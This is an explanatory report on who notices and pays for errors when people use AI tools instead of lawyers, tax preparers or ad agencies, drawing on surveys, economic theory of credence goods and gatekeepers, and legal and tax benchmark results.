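# Who Catches AI Errors When People Use AI Instead of a Lawyer, an Accountant or an Advertising Agency

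## What professionals checked, and the services that leave them out

Lawyers, accountants, tax preparers and advertising agencies produce court filings, contracts, tax returns, business accounts and adverts, which have consequences for the people who pay for them. Each is a professional intermediary, an expert who reviews a draft before it is used and takes responsibility for it. Software took over part of this work decades ago, starting with tax programs and fill-in legal forms. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has taken over much more since about 2023. A person can now get a lawsuit, a tax return or a month of adverts from a direct service, meaning a program whose work no professional reads before the person receives it.

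Programs and professionals both make mistakes. Removing the professional changes who can notice a mistake before the recipient (the court, tax authority or advertising platform that receives the finished work) acts on it, and who bears the loss if nobody notices.

### What the professional does besides writing the document

Much of what a client pays a professional for does not appear in the finished document, starting with the questions the professional asks. A tax preparer who receives a wage slip and a mortgage statement will ask whether the client also sold shares or rented out a room. Someone who reads only the finished return cannot tell that a fact is missing.

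A professional also corrects the client's mistakes. In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested whether six AI tools would do the same by asking how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An Isa is a tax-free savings account, and the yearly limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot advised on the whole £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. This was one question to models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't give an error rate for today's tools. It does show that a tool can accept a customer's mistake and give advice that could put them in breach of the tax rules.

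Professionals sometimes help clients by talking them out of a plan. *AI as a Legal Advisor* (Evans, 2026) describes a client of the University of Sussex law clinic who had used AI to learn her rights in a niche area of family law and was set on going to court. She had not considered mediation. The clinic's supervising solicitor said that most solicitors advise clients to settle and keep court as a last resort. This is a single anecdote, but the client's plan could have been a poor one even if everything the AI told her about her rights was correct. Accountants do the same job when they decline to claim a doubtful deduction, as do agencies when they tell a client to drop "clinically proven" from an advert.

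A lawyer or accountant then checks the draft against the law and the client's papers, and signs it. In a US federal court, the lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind the filing. US tax rules require a paid preparer to sign the return. If the work falls short of the standard of care owed to the client, the client can sue for malpractice, and the professional's insurer often pays the damages. A state bar or accountancy board can also take away the professional's licence. Neither the insurer nor the board reads the document beforehand, but the risk of a lawsuit or a lost licence gives the professional a reason to check it carefully.

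These protections are uneven. Many paid tax preparers in the United States hold no professional licence, and most states let lawyers practise without insurance. Advertising agencies are bound mainly by their contracts and advertising law, and no body licenses them. A customer who stops using a lawyer therefore gives up more formal protection than one who stops using an agency. Licensing rules also restrict who can provide legal services. Most US states prohibit providing them without a licence, known as the unauthorized practice of law, and the insurer Nippon Life has accused ChatGPT's maker OpenAI of this in a lawsuit.

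### How much checking each kind of service keeps

Most of the checking still happens when a professional uses AI and remains responsible for the result. Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software to accounting firms, criticizes general chatbots in *AI native tax preparation* for not providing full citations to primary authority or an audit trail showing how they reached a conclusion. The complaint is fair despite the company's commercial interest, because an accountant who cannot see where a figure came from has to redo the work to check it.

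A hybrid service offers or requires a professional's review at some step. In March 2026 LegalZoom (2026) announced a connector, an add-on that links its network of attorneys to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The user gives Claude a contract, and Claude picks out high-risk clauses and possible compliance problems. If something needs legal judgment, the user can book an attorney, who receives the contract, Claude's analysis and the whole conversation before the call. LegalZoom says the attorney validates the draft, adapts it to the client's state and circumstances, flags risks that the AI misses, and weighs those risks against the business aims.

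That is close to the full set of functions, but only for documents that reach an attorney. If Claude passes a bad clause and the user sees no reason to worry, no attorney reads it. The start-up Deduction has a similar weak point in its tax service. According to The Sociable, its AI agent handles documents, calculations and filings, while certified public accountants review "anything high-impact". A person or program has to decide what counts as high-impact, and a mistake there can mean that no accountant reviews a return that needed it.

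Form-filling software leaves out the professional by default and relies on fixed rules. The best-known example is Intuit's TurboTax, which is built around a tax engine, conventional code that computes a return from those rules and gives the same answer every time. Intuit has added AI around the engine, and TurboTax (2026) advertises automatic data entry for 90% of tax forms, with human experts available. But *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Keela Robison, an Intuit vice president, told Bloomberg in March 2026 that the company did not feel large language models could process taxes, "certainly not complicated taxes".

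An engine of this kind rarely makes arithmetic errors, but if the income entered is wrong, the tax will be wrong too. TurboTax scans a return for gaps, and AARP's *Tax Preparers Are Using AI to Help You File Your Returns* gives the example of a missing lender's name on a mortgage. Software can easily detect a blank field, but it has much more difficulty detecting a second job that the taxpayer never mentioned, unless it also has the employer's records.

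Legal form sites work in a similar way, and some of their customers now arrive from chatbots. OpenAI's *LegalNature turns conversational intent into completed legal documents* reports that when customers reached the form site LegalNature through adverts in ChatGPT, 95% of the documents they completed took less than an hour from arrival. The site's forms run to several pages, so these customers did supply details, but filling in a form cannot establish whether a power of attorney was the right document for them.

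A general chatbot may have no fixed rules either. This includes Claude when the user has not connected it to anything. Anthropic's *LegalZoom*, the listing for the LegalZoom connector, promises advice on when to hire an attorney and a direct route to one, but a person who only pastes a lease into Claude has no such route built in. Some chatbots can now also draw on tax software. TurboTax has a connector that brings estimates from its tax engine into Claude, and a similar app in ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters objects that general AI tools have no connection to a tax engine and so cannot run a compliant calculation, which is still true of a chatbot used on its own.

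Perplexity, an AI search company, went further in April 2026 with Computer for Taxes. The user uploads documents and answers questions about their finances, and the program then drafts a federal return on official forms, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns*. Users have to file the return themselves, which gives them at least one more chance to read it.

An agent that files or publishes by itself removes most of the occasion for a person to check the work. Instead's *Tax Filing* states, "You click file. The agent handles everything else." That includes the diagnostics, which are the warnings tax software raises before filing about missing forms and mismatched data. Someone used to have to look at each warning and decide what to do about it. Now the system that prepared the return also clears the warnings. Instead (2026) describes running the agent for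 dozens or hundreds of taxpayers at once, which suggests that its customers include accounting firms, where an accountant may still read the return before clicking. A business owner who clicks has only the agent's own checks to rely on.

Advertising is moving the same way. Google has announced Ask Advisor, which takes a request such as "find new customers for my hair care products", pulls product details from the shop's listing and sets up a campaign that the user can launch in a few clicks. In June 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began offering selected advertisers a tool that generates and tests adverts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In September it brought its Muse agent, which can draft whole campaigns, to small businesses (Revell, 2026, *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*).

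Muse asks for the user's approval before taking sensitive actions. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives acknowledge that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Users may therefore approve an action without reading what it is.

### How many people use these services

Surveys rarely separate these kinds of service. "Using AI for taxes" can mean asking a chatbot one question or handing it the whole return, and the published figures differ widely.

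The share of US adults who use AI chatbots for any purpose rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. Pew is non-partisan and surveyed 5,119 adults. Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026) reports that 26% of US workers planned to use AI for the tax returns they filed in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Adobe sells an AI assistant for documents and promotes it alongside the results. Of the 1,010 full-time workers it surveyed, 40% file as freelancers or entrepreneurs, a far larger share than in the US workforce. Freelancers reported more AI use (31%, against 22% of ordinary employees), but if they made up only a tenth of the sample, the overall figure would still be about 23%.

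The data-software company Qlik got a much lower result. Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* reports that 14% of men and 7% of women, or roughly one adult in ten, had used AI for tax help or planned to. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 2,001 people in late February 2026. It included people outside full-time work, which may explain part of the gap, and its figure is probably the better guide to the whole population. In a third poll, for the invoicing company Invoice Home, 37% of more than 2,000 US filers would consider AI instead of a tax professional, down from 43% in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Most Taxpayers Trust Tax Pros Over AI for Tax Preparation, Survey Finds*.

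The best evidence on legal questions is a UK survey, because it records what people did rather than what they might do. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people around the turn of 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

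So most chatbot users had another source that might have contradicted the chatbot, but they were less likely than non-users to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%). A few used the chatbot to check their lawyers' work. One was unimpressed to learn that a conveyancing solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height.

American evidence on legal use is weaker. Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,000 US adults surveyed by the law firm Kolmogorov Law would use AI before contacting a lawyer. The survey measured intent rather than actual use, and the firm behind it sells legal services.

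The closest available figure for the number of businesses that advertise with AI and no agency comes from Google itself. A Google executive said that two million accounts use the company's AI-generated advert material, according to AdExchanger's *Google rolls out chatbot agents for marketers*, but some of those accounts presumably belong to agencies. Half of the 1,000 US small business owners in a survey that Adobe paid for in May 2026 used AI tools at least occasionally, Business2Community reports, but that covers every kind of task.

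### Who could notice an error, and who pays for it

Joshua Youngblood helps Americans in trouble with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. A chatbot wrongly told one of his clients that crypto income under $3,000 did not need to be reported, according to a Bloomberg story that Shibu relays. The tool could have caught the error first, since some products check their output against fixed rules or run a second pass over it. The user could have caught it next, but presumably did not know the rule. A professional would have seen it after that if the client had hired one in time. The return then went to the IRS, which disagreed with the chatbot.

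In a lawsuit, the opposing party is another reader, with a strong reason to look for mistakes. A competitor may check an advert in the same way. Regulators usually come last, after somebody has suffered harm and complained. Each checker has a catch rate, the share of errors it notices among those that reach it. An uncaught error is one that gets past every checker and takes effect.

Some errors hurt only the person who makes them, so the other side has little reason to catch them. Zhiyao Pei, a consultant, asked three chatbots how a California business tax applied to him, got conflicting answers and paid the highest amount any of them suggested. If that was too much, the state has little reason to look for the mistake. Tax agencies also have little reason to look for deductions a filer missed. TurboTax says that in a pilot of a feature that searches for missed deductions, the software found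 more deductions or credits for 12% of filers.

In automated advertising, Meta or Google can supply the program that writes an advert, decide whether the advert may run, and earn money when it appears.

Whoever notices an error does not necessarily pay for it. A malpractice insurer may pay for a mistake it had no part in finding, and a court clerk may spot a false citation without owing anything. Taxpayers are responsible for errors on their returns whatever software they used, as AARP reminds its readers. Providers accept some of that risk or none of it. Intuit told the accounting press in 2024 that every TurboTax filer gets audit support and a guarantee of "100% accurate calculations", according to The Trusted Professional. The accuracy guarantee covers arithmetic, which the software seldom gets wrong, but not facts the taxpayer left out. Perplexity accepts no legal responsibility for its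 tax agent's errors, PYMNTS notes.

Responsibility for errors is less settled for legal tools. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a report for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, found that experts could place responsibility with the developer, the law firm, the platform or the user. Regulation there applies mainly to authorised professionals, but members of the public consulted for the report expected a route to compensation even when the tool was free. To use any such route, a customer would also have to learn that something went wrong. They may well not, because legal and tax advice are what economists call credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

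## What theory predicts about who will notice an error

### Why the buyer is a poor checker

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, after they consume it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, which buyers cannot judge even after they have used it. Repairs are the usual example.

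Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, combined earlier models of these markets into one. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. An expert finds out, then supplies either a cheap treatment, which fixes only minor problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both. The customer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. The customer notices an error only when the expert supplies the cheap treatment for a major problem, because the problem remains and, for example, the car still doesn't start.

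Legal and tax work often lacks even that signal. A simple will may be wrong for someone with a complicated estate, but it looks finished, and the problem may surface only after the person dies. A tax return that leaves out income can produce a refund, just as a correct one can.

Someone who could not tell whether a solicitor's indemnity clause was sound cannot tell whether a chatbot's is, because checking either takes the same knowledge of the law. A chatbot will explain its clause as often as the user asks, which is more than most solicitors will do, but the user then has to judge the explanation. Second opinions help a little. Pei, the consultant who asked three chatbots about a California tax, could see from their disagreement that at least one was wrong, but he still did not know which.

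Customers of professionals have coped by relying on protections outside the document. Dulleck and Kerschbamer single out liability, which stops an expert from supplying the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one, and verifiability, which lets the customer prove which treatment the expert supplied. If customers are all alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them, either protection is enough for the market to keep experts honest. With verifiability, for instance, experts charge the same markup on both treatments, so they gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. If neither protection holds, experts always supply the cheap treatment at a single price. Customers expect this, and the market closes unless the chance that the cheap treatment will work is worth that price to them.

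Direct services look close to the case with neither protection. Perplexity accepts no legal responsibility for its tax agent's errors, and a customer who receives a contract cannot see how much checking went into it. But the bad result depends on one treatment costing more than the other, because otherwise the expert has no motive to cheat. A more careful chatbot answer takes some extra computing, which usually costs the provider far less than an extra hour costs a lawyer, so the temptation to skimp is probably weaker.

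The theory's bigger limit is that it is about cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability, and a chatbot gains nothing by inventing a court decision. Equal markups do not prevent honest mistakes. Liability still might make them less common, since a provider that pays for errors has a reason to spend money on reducing them.

One of their results resembles the way many people now combine chatbots with lawyers. Under some conditions, customers go first to a cheap expert, who treats minor problems and sends major ones elsewhere, as a backyard garage might send a car to the dealer. This works only if the cheap expert is liable, because otherwise the expert can treat a major problem as a minor one and keep the customer. A chatbot does the same thing when it answers a question it should have passed to a lawyer, though it has no motive to keep the customer.

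### Who can stop an error, and who can do it cheaply

When buyers can't check the work for errors, someone else has to. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied liability for private parties, such as lawyers and accountants, who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant can stop a false return by refusing to sign it, but only while the client needs an accountant, and a client with software can file without one.

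*The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (Gilson, 1990) examines an earlier version of this problem, in which a company sues a rival to impose costs on it, whatever the suit's legal merits. Gilson argued that clients who didn't know whether they would end up suing or being sued would all want lawyers to act as gatekeepers and refuse such cases. But a client who already has a rival to hurt would prefer a lawyer who accepts the case. Gilson therefore thought the threat to gatekeeping came from clients, who might not tolerate a refusal. Software that drafts a complaint for anyone who asks gives every client a way around a reluctant lawyer. Gilson admitted that he had no reliable data showing that lawyers had ever been effective gatekeepers, and it would be a mistake to assume that they were.

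There are good reasons to doubt that professionals will catch errors. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services and that detecting misconduct is a sideline. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. These objections are strongest when an error favours the client, such as a deduction the client was not entitled to. When the error hurts the client, as a missed deduction does, the client is paying the professional to find it, so the conflict of interest largely disappears.

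Platforms may take over part of the gatekeeper's job. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2021) describes how public authorities already require very large firms to police other businesses. Facebook, for example, has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards. A platform that can refuse an advert has the power Kraakman described. But it earns money from the adverts it accepts, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an accountant with a valuable client.

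The legal scholar Guido Calabresi analyzed accidents by looking for the cheapest cost avoider, an idea that Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) cover in their survey of accident law. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Tort* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing the loss on whichever party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison, even if that party did nothing wrong.

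Whether an error is caught can depend on who bears the loss. Suppose one lease in 100 from a drafting tool contains an error that costs the tenant $10,000, an average loss of $100 per lease. A lawyer would find the error but charge $300 to check each lease. The provider could add an automatic test that finds it for $2 per lease. A provider that bears the loss will run the test, but a tenant who bears it will not spend $300 to avoid an average loss of $100. When tenants bear the loss, the provider also has little reason to run the test, because tenants cannot tell which tools are more accurate and so will not pay extra for one that has it.

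Who can most easily prevent the harm depends on the error. The provider is usually best placed to fix an outdated tax threshold, since one correction serves every customer. The taxpayer may be the only one who knows about cash income from a weekend job, although the software can prompt for it. If an employer reported wages from that job, the tax authority already has the figure.

Drug law has already had to deal with sellers that bypass the professional. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products, but under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug can warn the doctor instead, because the doctor weighs the drug's risks for each patient. The best-known exception comes from the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), usually called Perez v. Wyeth.

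Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the upper arm. From 1991 it advertised on television and in women's magazines. The women who sued said the adverts praised Norplant's convenience and mentioned none of its dangers, and the court had to accept their account at that stage. The lower courts held that warning doctors was enough.

The Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to two. It said the rule rested on four premises: courts did not want to come between doctor and patient, patients' consent mattered little when the doctor knew best, manufacturers could not reach patients, and the subject was too complex for patients. Direct advertising removed all of these except possibly the last. A manufacturer that advertises to patients must therefore warn them too. A court will presume that a warning is adequate if it complies with federal drug rules, unless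 the patient proves otherwise. The doctor's involvement does not automatically release the manufacturer.

Perez was a minority position. A federal appeals court applying Texas law had just reached the opposite result on the same product, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) found no other court that had adopted the advertising exception by then. The two dissenting judges in Perez thought New Jersey's legislature had already settled the matter in the manufacturers' favour.

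A doctor still had to implant Wyeth's Norplant, whereas a direct AI service involves no professional. A closer comparison is an older exception the court discussed, for mass polio vaccination clinics. No physician weighed the risks for each patient at these clinics, so the manufacturer had to warn patients itself. By the same reasoning, the provider of a tax or legal tool with no professional involved would have to warn users itself.

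A warning may not help the user much. A line telling people to consult a lawyer is a warning of sorts, like "see your doctor" in a drug advert. The New Jersey court quoted research finding that the drug advert line did not give consumers a sufficient understanding of the risks, and that many took such warnings as general reassurance. Even a specific warning leaves the checking to the user, who may not be able to do it.

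### Counting the errors that get through

If the checkers' misses are independent, the number of uncaught errors follows from their catch rates:

uncaught errors = errors made × (1 − first catch rate) × (1 − second catch rate) × …

with one bracket for every checker. Independence means that an error the first checker missed is no harder than average for the next one to spot.

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 documents contain 100 errors in total. If a professional checks them and catches 70% of the errors, 30 reach the recipient. A recipient that catches 30% of those finds 9 and misses 21. If a user who catches only 10% checks the documents instead, 90 errors reach the recipient, which finds 27 at the same rate and misses 63.

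The tool would have to make a third as many errors, about 33 in 1,000 documents, to bring the total back to 21. That fraction depends only on the shares of errors that the professional misses (30%) and the user misses (90%), because the recipient's catch rate is the same in both cases. If the tool did not improve, the recipient would have to catch about 77% of the errors that reach it, instead of 30%, to make up the difference.

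The recipient's own catches have tripled as well, from 9 to 27. A court or tax authority would find more mistakes even though it had not become better at finding them. Those 27 mistakes can still harm the client, because one found by a court can lose them the case, whereas a professional's correction before filing costs them part of a fee.

In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticizes earlier theory for assuming that each gatekeeper can prevent fraud independently, when several of them work on the same deal and depend on one another. People who check a document are often not independent either. For example, a professional and a court clerk can both spot a missing signature, and both may overlook a fact that the client never mentioned.

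Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are plain and 50 are hidden. The professional catches 45 of the plain ones and 25 of the hidden ones, which is still 70% overall. If the recipient saw all 100 errors, it would catch 30 of the plain ones and none of the hidden ones, which is still 30% overall. The user catches 10 plain errors and no hidden ones. The table compares this with the independent case.

| Misses | First checker | First checker catches | Reach the recipient | Recipient catches | Uncaught |
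|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Professional | 70 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Independent | User | 10 | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Shared blind spots | Professional | 70 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Shared blind spots | User | 10 | 90 | 24 | 66 |

After the professional has finished, most of the remaining errors are hidden, and the recipient finds only 3 of the 30. After the user has finished, the recipient finds 24 of the 90 that remain. Its catch rate rises from 10% to 27% although its methods are the same, so a court's record with lawyers' filings is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch in filings from people using AI.

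Blind spots do not reverse the ranking at these catch rates. If the recipient could catch only errors that the professional had already caught, 30 errors would remain, which is still fewer than the 60 that would remain if the user and the recipient never caught the same error.

AI can itself cause people to miss errors, because a second check by the same model may add little. A chatbot asked to check its own draft may repeat its misreading of the law, and an opponent who reviews the document with the same model may miss the error too.

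Checkers who have different information can catch more errors than the formula predicts. For example, a tax authority can use employers' wage reports to find income that the accountant never heard about. Tuch's 2017 article discusses a related problem, in which gatekeepers suspect nothing until they pool what they know, and suggests encouraging them to collaborate.

### What the person would have done otherwise

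The example above fixes the number of documents at 1,000, no matter who checks them. In practice, cheaper drafting changes how many people produce a document. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or give up. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes legal-AI benchmarks that the paper cites. The model does not use the benchmark results, so the authors' affiliation matters less here than it would for a claim about how good the tools are.

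The person chooses whichever option has the highest expected payoff:

- hiring a lawyer: chance of success with a lawyer × value of the claim − lawyer's fee
- self-representation: chance of success alone × value of the claim − cost of drafting
- giving up: zero

AI enters only by reducing the cost of drafting. Self-representation then becomes the best choice for claims between two values:

lowest claim = drafting cost ÷ chance alone

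highest claim = (lawyer's fee − drafting cost) ÷ (chance with a lawyer − chance alone)

A claim below the lowest value is not worth the trouble of drafting, and for a claim above the highest value, the better odds with a lawyer are worth the fee.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that drafting costs $1,000 in time and effort, a lawyer charges $5,000, and the chance of success is 0.2 without a lawyer and 0.6 with one. People then represent themselves for claims worth between $5,000 and $10,000. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $200, the range widens to between $1,000 and $12,000.

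People used to abandon claims between $1,000 and $5,000, which make up two-thirds of the added range. Someone owed $3,000 would have lost $400 on average by suing alone and $3,200 by hiring a lawyer. With cheap drafting, the same person gains $400 on average. Only people with claims between $10,000 and $12,000 switch from hiring a lawyer to suing alone. The size of each group depends on how common such claims are, but small claims are probably more common than large ones.

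So for most of these new litigants, the right comparison is often with no help at all. Judging their documents against a lawyer's would make AI look worse than it is for them. Errors can increase while people become better off, because an abandoned claim produces no document and so no errors. Comparing AI with no help suits legal claims and adverts better than tax returns, because a tenant can drop a claim and a shop can go without an advert, but most people who owe a tax return cannot lawfully skip it.

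The model predicts that a few people will drop their lawyers. Someone with an $11,000 claim, for example, would net an average of $1,600 with a lawyer and $2,000 going alone with cheap drafting. Going alone saves nearly all of the fee but lowers the chance of winning from three in five to one in five.

The model also leaves out any cost of losing beyond the cost of drafting. For the person owed $3,000, an average penalty of $500 after a loss would wipe out the gain. If a court ordered that person to pay the other side's costs, the bill could easily be more than $500.

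Zhang and colleagues hold the chances of success fixed in their model to isolate the effect of cheaper drafting, and they caution that cheaper drafting does not ensure quality. AI could raise a person's real chance of winning without a lawyer. It could also produce a polished complaint that makes a weak case look strong to the person filing it, who is a poor judge of legal work. Their model excludes this second possibility because everyone in it knows their own odds.

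Suppose people come to believe that their chance of winning without a lawyer is 0.4. They will then represent themselves for claims from $500 up to $24,000. That is a good choice if the belief is correct, but if the true chance is still 0.2, someone with a $20,000 claim will gain an average of $3,800 alone instead of $7,000 with a lawyer. The number of people filing without a lawyer, which has risen in US federal civil courts since ChatGPT appeared, would be the same whether the belief was right or wrong.

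## Tests of AI tools on legal and tax work

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of made-up cases with known answers, to measure how often AI tools make mistakes. Journalists run similar, smaller tests by asking chatbots tax questions about invented taxpayers. The scores roughly show how many errors the tools make before anyone checks. The individual mistakes are at least as useful, because they show which errors a customer could have noticed.

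### Tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could calculate a US federal income tax return. The researchers work at Column Tax, which builds tax engines, and they took 51 returns from the set they use to test their own engine. The returns are for invented taxpayers with fairly simple affairs. Each model received every fact it needed, already sorted into labelled fields, and had to fill in the main tax form. A return counted as correct only if every line the researchers checked matched the engine's figure to the dollar.

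In 2025 the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right. It got 81% of the lines right, but a single mistake can carry through to many of the lines below it. With a tolerance of $5 a line, the share of returns it got right rose to 52%. Many of the small misses came from applying the tax rates directly, which is how most people think the tax works. The IRS tells anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table instead, which goes up in steps of $50. In one case, Claude Opus 4 gave $2,789 for a taxpayer who owed $2,792 on a taxable income of $26,000. In a more serious error, Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed up the lines of the form for a health insurance credit and used the wrong federal poverty level.

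Those models are long out of date. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues published scores in *Law And Order* for current models on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns fully right without web access and 66% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% without it and 64% with it. With web access and the $5 tolerance, GPT-6 still got 22% of returns wrong, so most of the returns it didn't get fully right with web access were off by more than $5.

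The same models did far better when they wrote a tax program instead of filling in a tax return. In Han and colleagues' system, a model turns each line of each form into a small piece of code. The system runs the code on a few returns with known answers, and the model rewrites the code for any line that comes out wrong. GPT-6's finished program got every TaxCalcBench return right, although it had not been run on any of them before. Opus 5.5 reached 95% with a simpler version of the same method.

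That is strong evidence for letting fixed code do the calculation, as tax software companies do. It doesn't prove that the program is right for everybody, because the test returns cover only about 73% of the branches in the code (the "if this, then that" paths). A mistake in a program also repeats in every return that uses the faulty code. The older GPT-5.5 wrote a program for the 2024 tax year that got the refund line wrong, which made the return wrong for every taxpayer who was due a refund.

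TaxCalcBench leaves out much of a preparer's job because the AI doesn't have to gather the facts. *TaxLab* (formerly TaxBench), a newer benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests some of that work. The AI agent gets part of an invented taxpayer's information, a library of IRS guidance and an empty return. It has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the missing information, and the simulated taxpayer answers only the specific question asked.

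On TaxLab's 55 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of perfect returns, with every important field correct in 64% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome more often, in 82% of cases, but its rate of perfect returns was no more than 64%. So in at least 18% of cases, Fable reached the right final outcome with at least one important field wrong. A taxpayer who checked only the refund would not have noticed these errors.

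### What chatbots tell ordinary taxpayers

In March 2026 The New York Times gave Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok eight fictional tax situations that the filing company TaxSlayer had written as training material. The chatbots' refunds or tax bills were off by more than $2,000 on average, according to The Star's *A word to the wise*, which reprints the article. They made mistakes even when they had all the forms. The most advanced models did better when the reporters first sorted all the information by IRS document, but that sorting is much of the difficult work. In one case Claude calculated a smaller refund than the taxpayer was owed, and a real customer could easily have lost that money without knowing.

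The personal finance site NerdWallet tested chatbots' tax advice rather than finished returns. Three of its staff each put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which produced 63 conversations. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the chatbots scored almost perfectly on the three questions taken from an IRS practice quiz for tax preparers. For the other four, the staff posed as invented people and gave some details only if the chatbot asked. One of these people was a 19-year-old college student in Massachusetts who had earned about $12,000 from a summer job in New York, traded some crypto and won $700 betting on sports.

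The answers to these were much less reliable. Chatbots gave a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000, said a new Tesla qualified for a tax credit that no longer existed, and told people to file in the wrong state. The testers used the default version of each chatbot, as most customers would, and those versions are now several generations old.

Woock thought most of the invented taxpayers would have been fine in the end, because questions from tax software or an accountant would have filtered out the errors. That seems right for the standard deduction, which tax software fills in automatically. But it depends on the customer still using such software rather than an agent like Perplexity's that drafts the whole return. Woock was more worried about tax planning, where bad advice may take years to surface and an amended return can't undo decisions based on it.

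### Legal research

The best-known test of AI legal tools is now out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The vendors had promoted this method as a way to nearly eliminate invented citations, but the tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

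The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support the claim. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The LexisNexis tool applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

By October 2025, the tools were beating lawyers on some questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI, on 200 questions typical of private practice. All four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, one of the legal research products, scored 80% on accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire release from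 Alexi's maker.

The results for specialist products need some caution. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. ChatGPT's result is more relevant to a person without a lawyer. Although it is a general chatbot, it did about as well as products built for law firms, at least on well-posed questions, but a tenant with a problem may not know which question to ask.

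The tools still fail to give fully correct answers to about half of harder questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) in early November, with fully correct answers to 56% of questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score in July was 48%.

### Nearly right and fully right

Scores on these tests depend heavily on whether the grader gives partial credit. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, gives no partial credit. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent has to read the target company's contracts, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo about the risks. Lawyers planted nine issues in the documents and broke them into 57 pass-or-fail criteria. One criterion requires the memo to mention that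 an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale.

A memo that meets 55 of the 57 criteria would score 96% with partial credit. Harvey counts it as a failure because a missing point might change the price of the deal.

In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a November run of Harvey's benchmark, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the 120 tasks. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the private tasks are similar, only about 10% would pass if the misses were spread at random, so the misses must be concentrated in some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, found a similar gap in a separate July run, in which Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria and passed 14.2% of the tasks.

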